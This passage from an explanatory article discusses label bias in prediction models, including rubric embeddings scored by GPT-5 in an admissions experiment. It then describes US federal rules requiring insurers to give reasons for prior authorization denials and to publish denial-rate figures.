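The other comparison used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released on the care-management score, with medical costs as the training label. The fuller model had 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, while the simple one had 128, all describing current health. At every program size, the simple model identified more patients who later had at least three chronic conditions, and it enrolled more Black patients. This evidence is stronger because it uses a measure of later health instead of a simulated outcome, though the released data are a synthetic copy of the originals.

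Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for a small group of people, even one too small to train a model on, to check which inputs help. In the diabetes data, a model without insurance status did better than one that included it, but worse than one that modeled the missed diagnoses.

#### Rubric embeddings

Dropping a single field does little when the inputs are long documents. Software usually turns such text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its content, and a model can recover facts from those numbers that nobody meant to include. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) demonstrates this with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Gender was not an input, but a model could recover it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers removed names,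 pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the text, the AUC was still 0.81. A clinic's identity might be just as hard to remove from its claims and letters.

One alternative is to list the factors that should matter and give the model only those. Researchers worked with admissions staff to write 396 criteria, such as coursework, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored each application on the criteria, and a simple model learned to predict the admissions score from the results.

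To test the method, the researchers treated the program's real scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth and then distorted them. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points, trained models on the distorted scores, and admitted the top 20 percent by prediction. With the ordinary embeddings, the share of women admitted fell to almost zero at the largest distortion, and the average true score of the admitted class fell too. The rubric model showed virtually no bias between male and female versions of the same application. At every level of distortion, its admitted class was the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores of all the methods compared.

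The rubric model predicted the true scores more accurately than the ordinary model did, but the distorted scores less accurately. A developer who compared the two on past decisions would have rejected the better model, as in the example of the two models tested on recorded denials.

The experiment distorted scores only by gender, which the rubric left out. When Isley and colleagues instead rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the reward grew. The rubric included field of study, so the model learned to overvalue a legitimate criterion. Building the rubric also took staff time and manual checks of the software's scoring.

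For prior authorization, a rubric might cover the severity of symptoms and the treatments a patient has already tried, and omit the clinic, the form and the filing date. Clerical errors could still affect the scores through missing documents. If an understaffed clinic forgets to attach the physiotherapy notes, the software will find no earlier treatment and score the patient low on that criterion, unless the rubric records "no evidence in the file" separately from "not tried".

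### Changing the record

All these repairs would be easier if organizations recorded why they refused a case. Since January 2026, a federal rule (CMS, 2024) has required some American insurers to give the provider a specific reason whenever they refuse prior authorization, however the provider submitted the request. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on HealthCare.gov, but not requests for drugs.

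CMS declined to define "specific reason" in the regulation, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*. The agency's explanatory notes give examples, such as citing the plan provision behind the refusal. McDermott+'s *Prior Authorization Final Rule Summary* (2024) describes the standard as giving a provider enough detail to understand the refusal and know how to resubmit or appeal. Such a notice should distinguish a missing document from a judgment about the patient, since the provider would respond differently to each. But insurers can choose their own wording, so a developer who pools several insurers' notices will still have to sort the reasons into categories.

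A further change, due in January 2027, may help more. Insurers will have to offer an electronic connection that returns an approval, a denial with its reason, or a request for more information. If insurers ask for more information when a file is incomplete, the data will show the request as undecided rather than denied. But these three options don't prevent an insurer from denying an incomplete request instead.

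The rule also requires insurers to publish yearly figures, and the first set, for 2025, was due by March 31, 2026. KFF collected them from 14 large insurers. On average, insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14 percent in Medicaid managed care and 18 percent on HealthCare.gov. Rates for individual insurers ranged from 2 to 25 percent.

The published figures don't show how many of these denials were on the merits. Insurers must tell the provider the reason for a denial but need not publish it, according to KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026). They also need not break the figures down by type of service or give the number of requests. An insurer that reports approving 0 percent of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. Some insurers exempt providers from prior authorization if they nearly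 always approve those providers' requests. This removes easy approvals from the count and raises the denial rate, even if the insurer judges the remaining requests as before.

Even overall approval and denial rates are hard to interpret. In April, KFF found that UnitedHealthcare's website reported approving 95 percent of Medicare Advantage requests. In August, KFF put UnitedHealth's denial rate for standard Medicare Advantage requests at 17 percent. The two figures may differ in which plans or types of request they cover, or in how appeals are counted.

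CMS updated its reporting template in July 2026 and now recommends that insurers explain any problems with their data, according to Word & Brown's *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%* (2026). A proposed rule would add new measures and require insurers to report the counts behind their rates, so that readers could tell whether a rate of zero is meaningful. As part of certification for 2027, insurers on HealthCare.gov will begin to report data on requests made before treatment and their reasons for denying out-of-network claims. KFF suggests a simpler way to improve the existing tallies, which is to report how many claims insurers ever denied for each reason instead of adding up every reason. Washington and Massachusetts already publish prior authorization figures by type of service, including figures for drugs.
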